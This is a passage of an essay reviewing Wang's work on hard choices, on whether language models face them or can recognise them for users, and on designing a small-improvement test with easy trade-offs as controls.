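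Wang and colleagues also let the model infer a user's preference from three examples of her past behavior. If each example favors one side, the three can't split evenly, so even a user who is completely torn will seem to lean one way. The method suits a user who wants caution one day and risk the next, provided that she states her current preference or her recent behavior makes it clear.

### Testing language models on hard choices

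Wang accepts that an advanced language model can say that a choice is hard and explain what favors each option, but he denies that the model itself faces a hard choice. In his view, it predicts what a decision-maker would say and has no stake in whether a holiday is in Lisbon or Barcelona. Many people already take hard choices to a chatbot, and this objection matters less when the model is an adviser. A patient needs the chatbot to recognize correctly when neither response to her situation is better, whether or not it is torn itself.

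Wang finds that the studies he reviewed do not test this. Some apply methods from economics to measure how rational a model's choices are, and they assume that for any two options the model either prefers one or is indifferent. Studies of ethical dilemmas examine which value a model favors when two conflict. Another study looks at when a model has to use its own discretion, defined as cases where its principles disagree. But principles disagree in easy cases too, such as the choice between the blunt response A and the curt, evasive one that is very slightly kinder.

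Wang also argues that choice behavior alone can never clearly separate a gap from equality or uncertainty. He is right about uncertainty, but the small-improvement test, which he uses himself, separates a gap from equality using only behavior. Researchers could give this test to a language model, letting it answer that neither response is better, and repeat the questions with the responses in a different order and wording.

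A model that passed would answer as a person with a gap would. To check whether those answers were right for a particular user, researchers would have to ask her the same questions. They would also need to include easy trade-offs, such as A against the curt response. Otherwise, a model that classified every conflict between values as a hard choice would get a perfect score.
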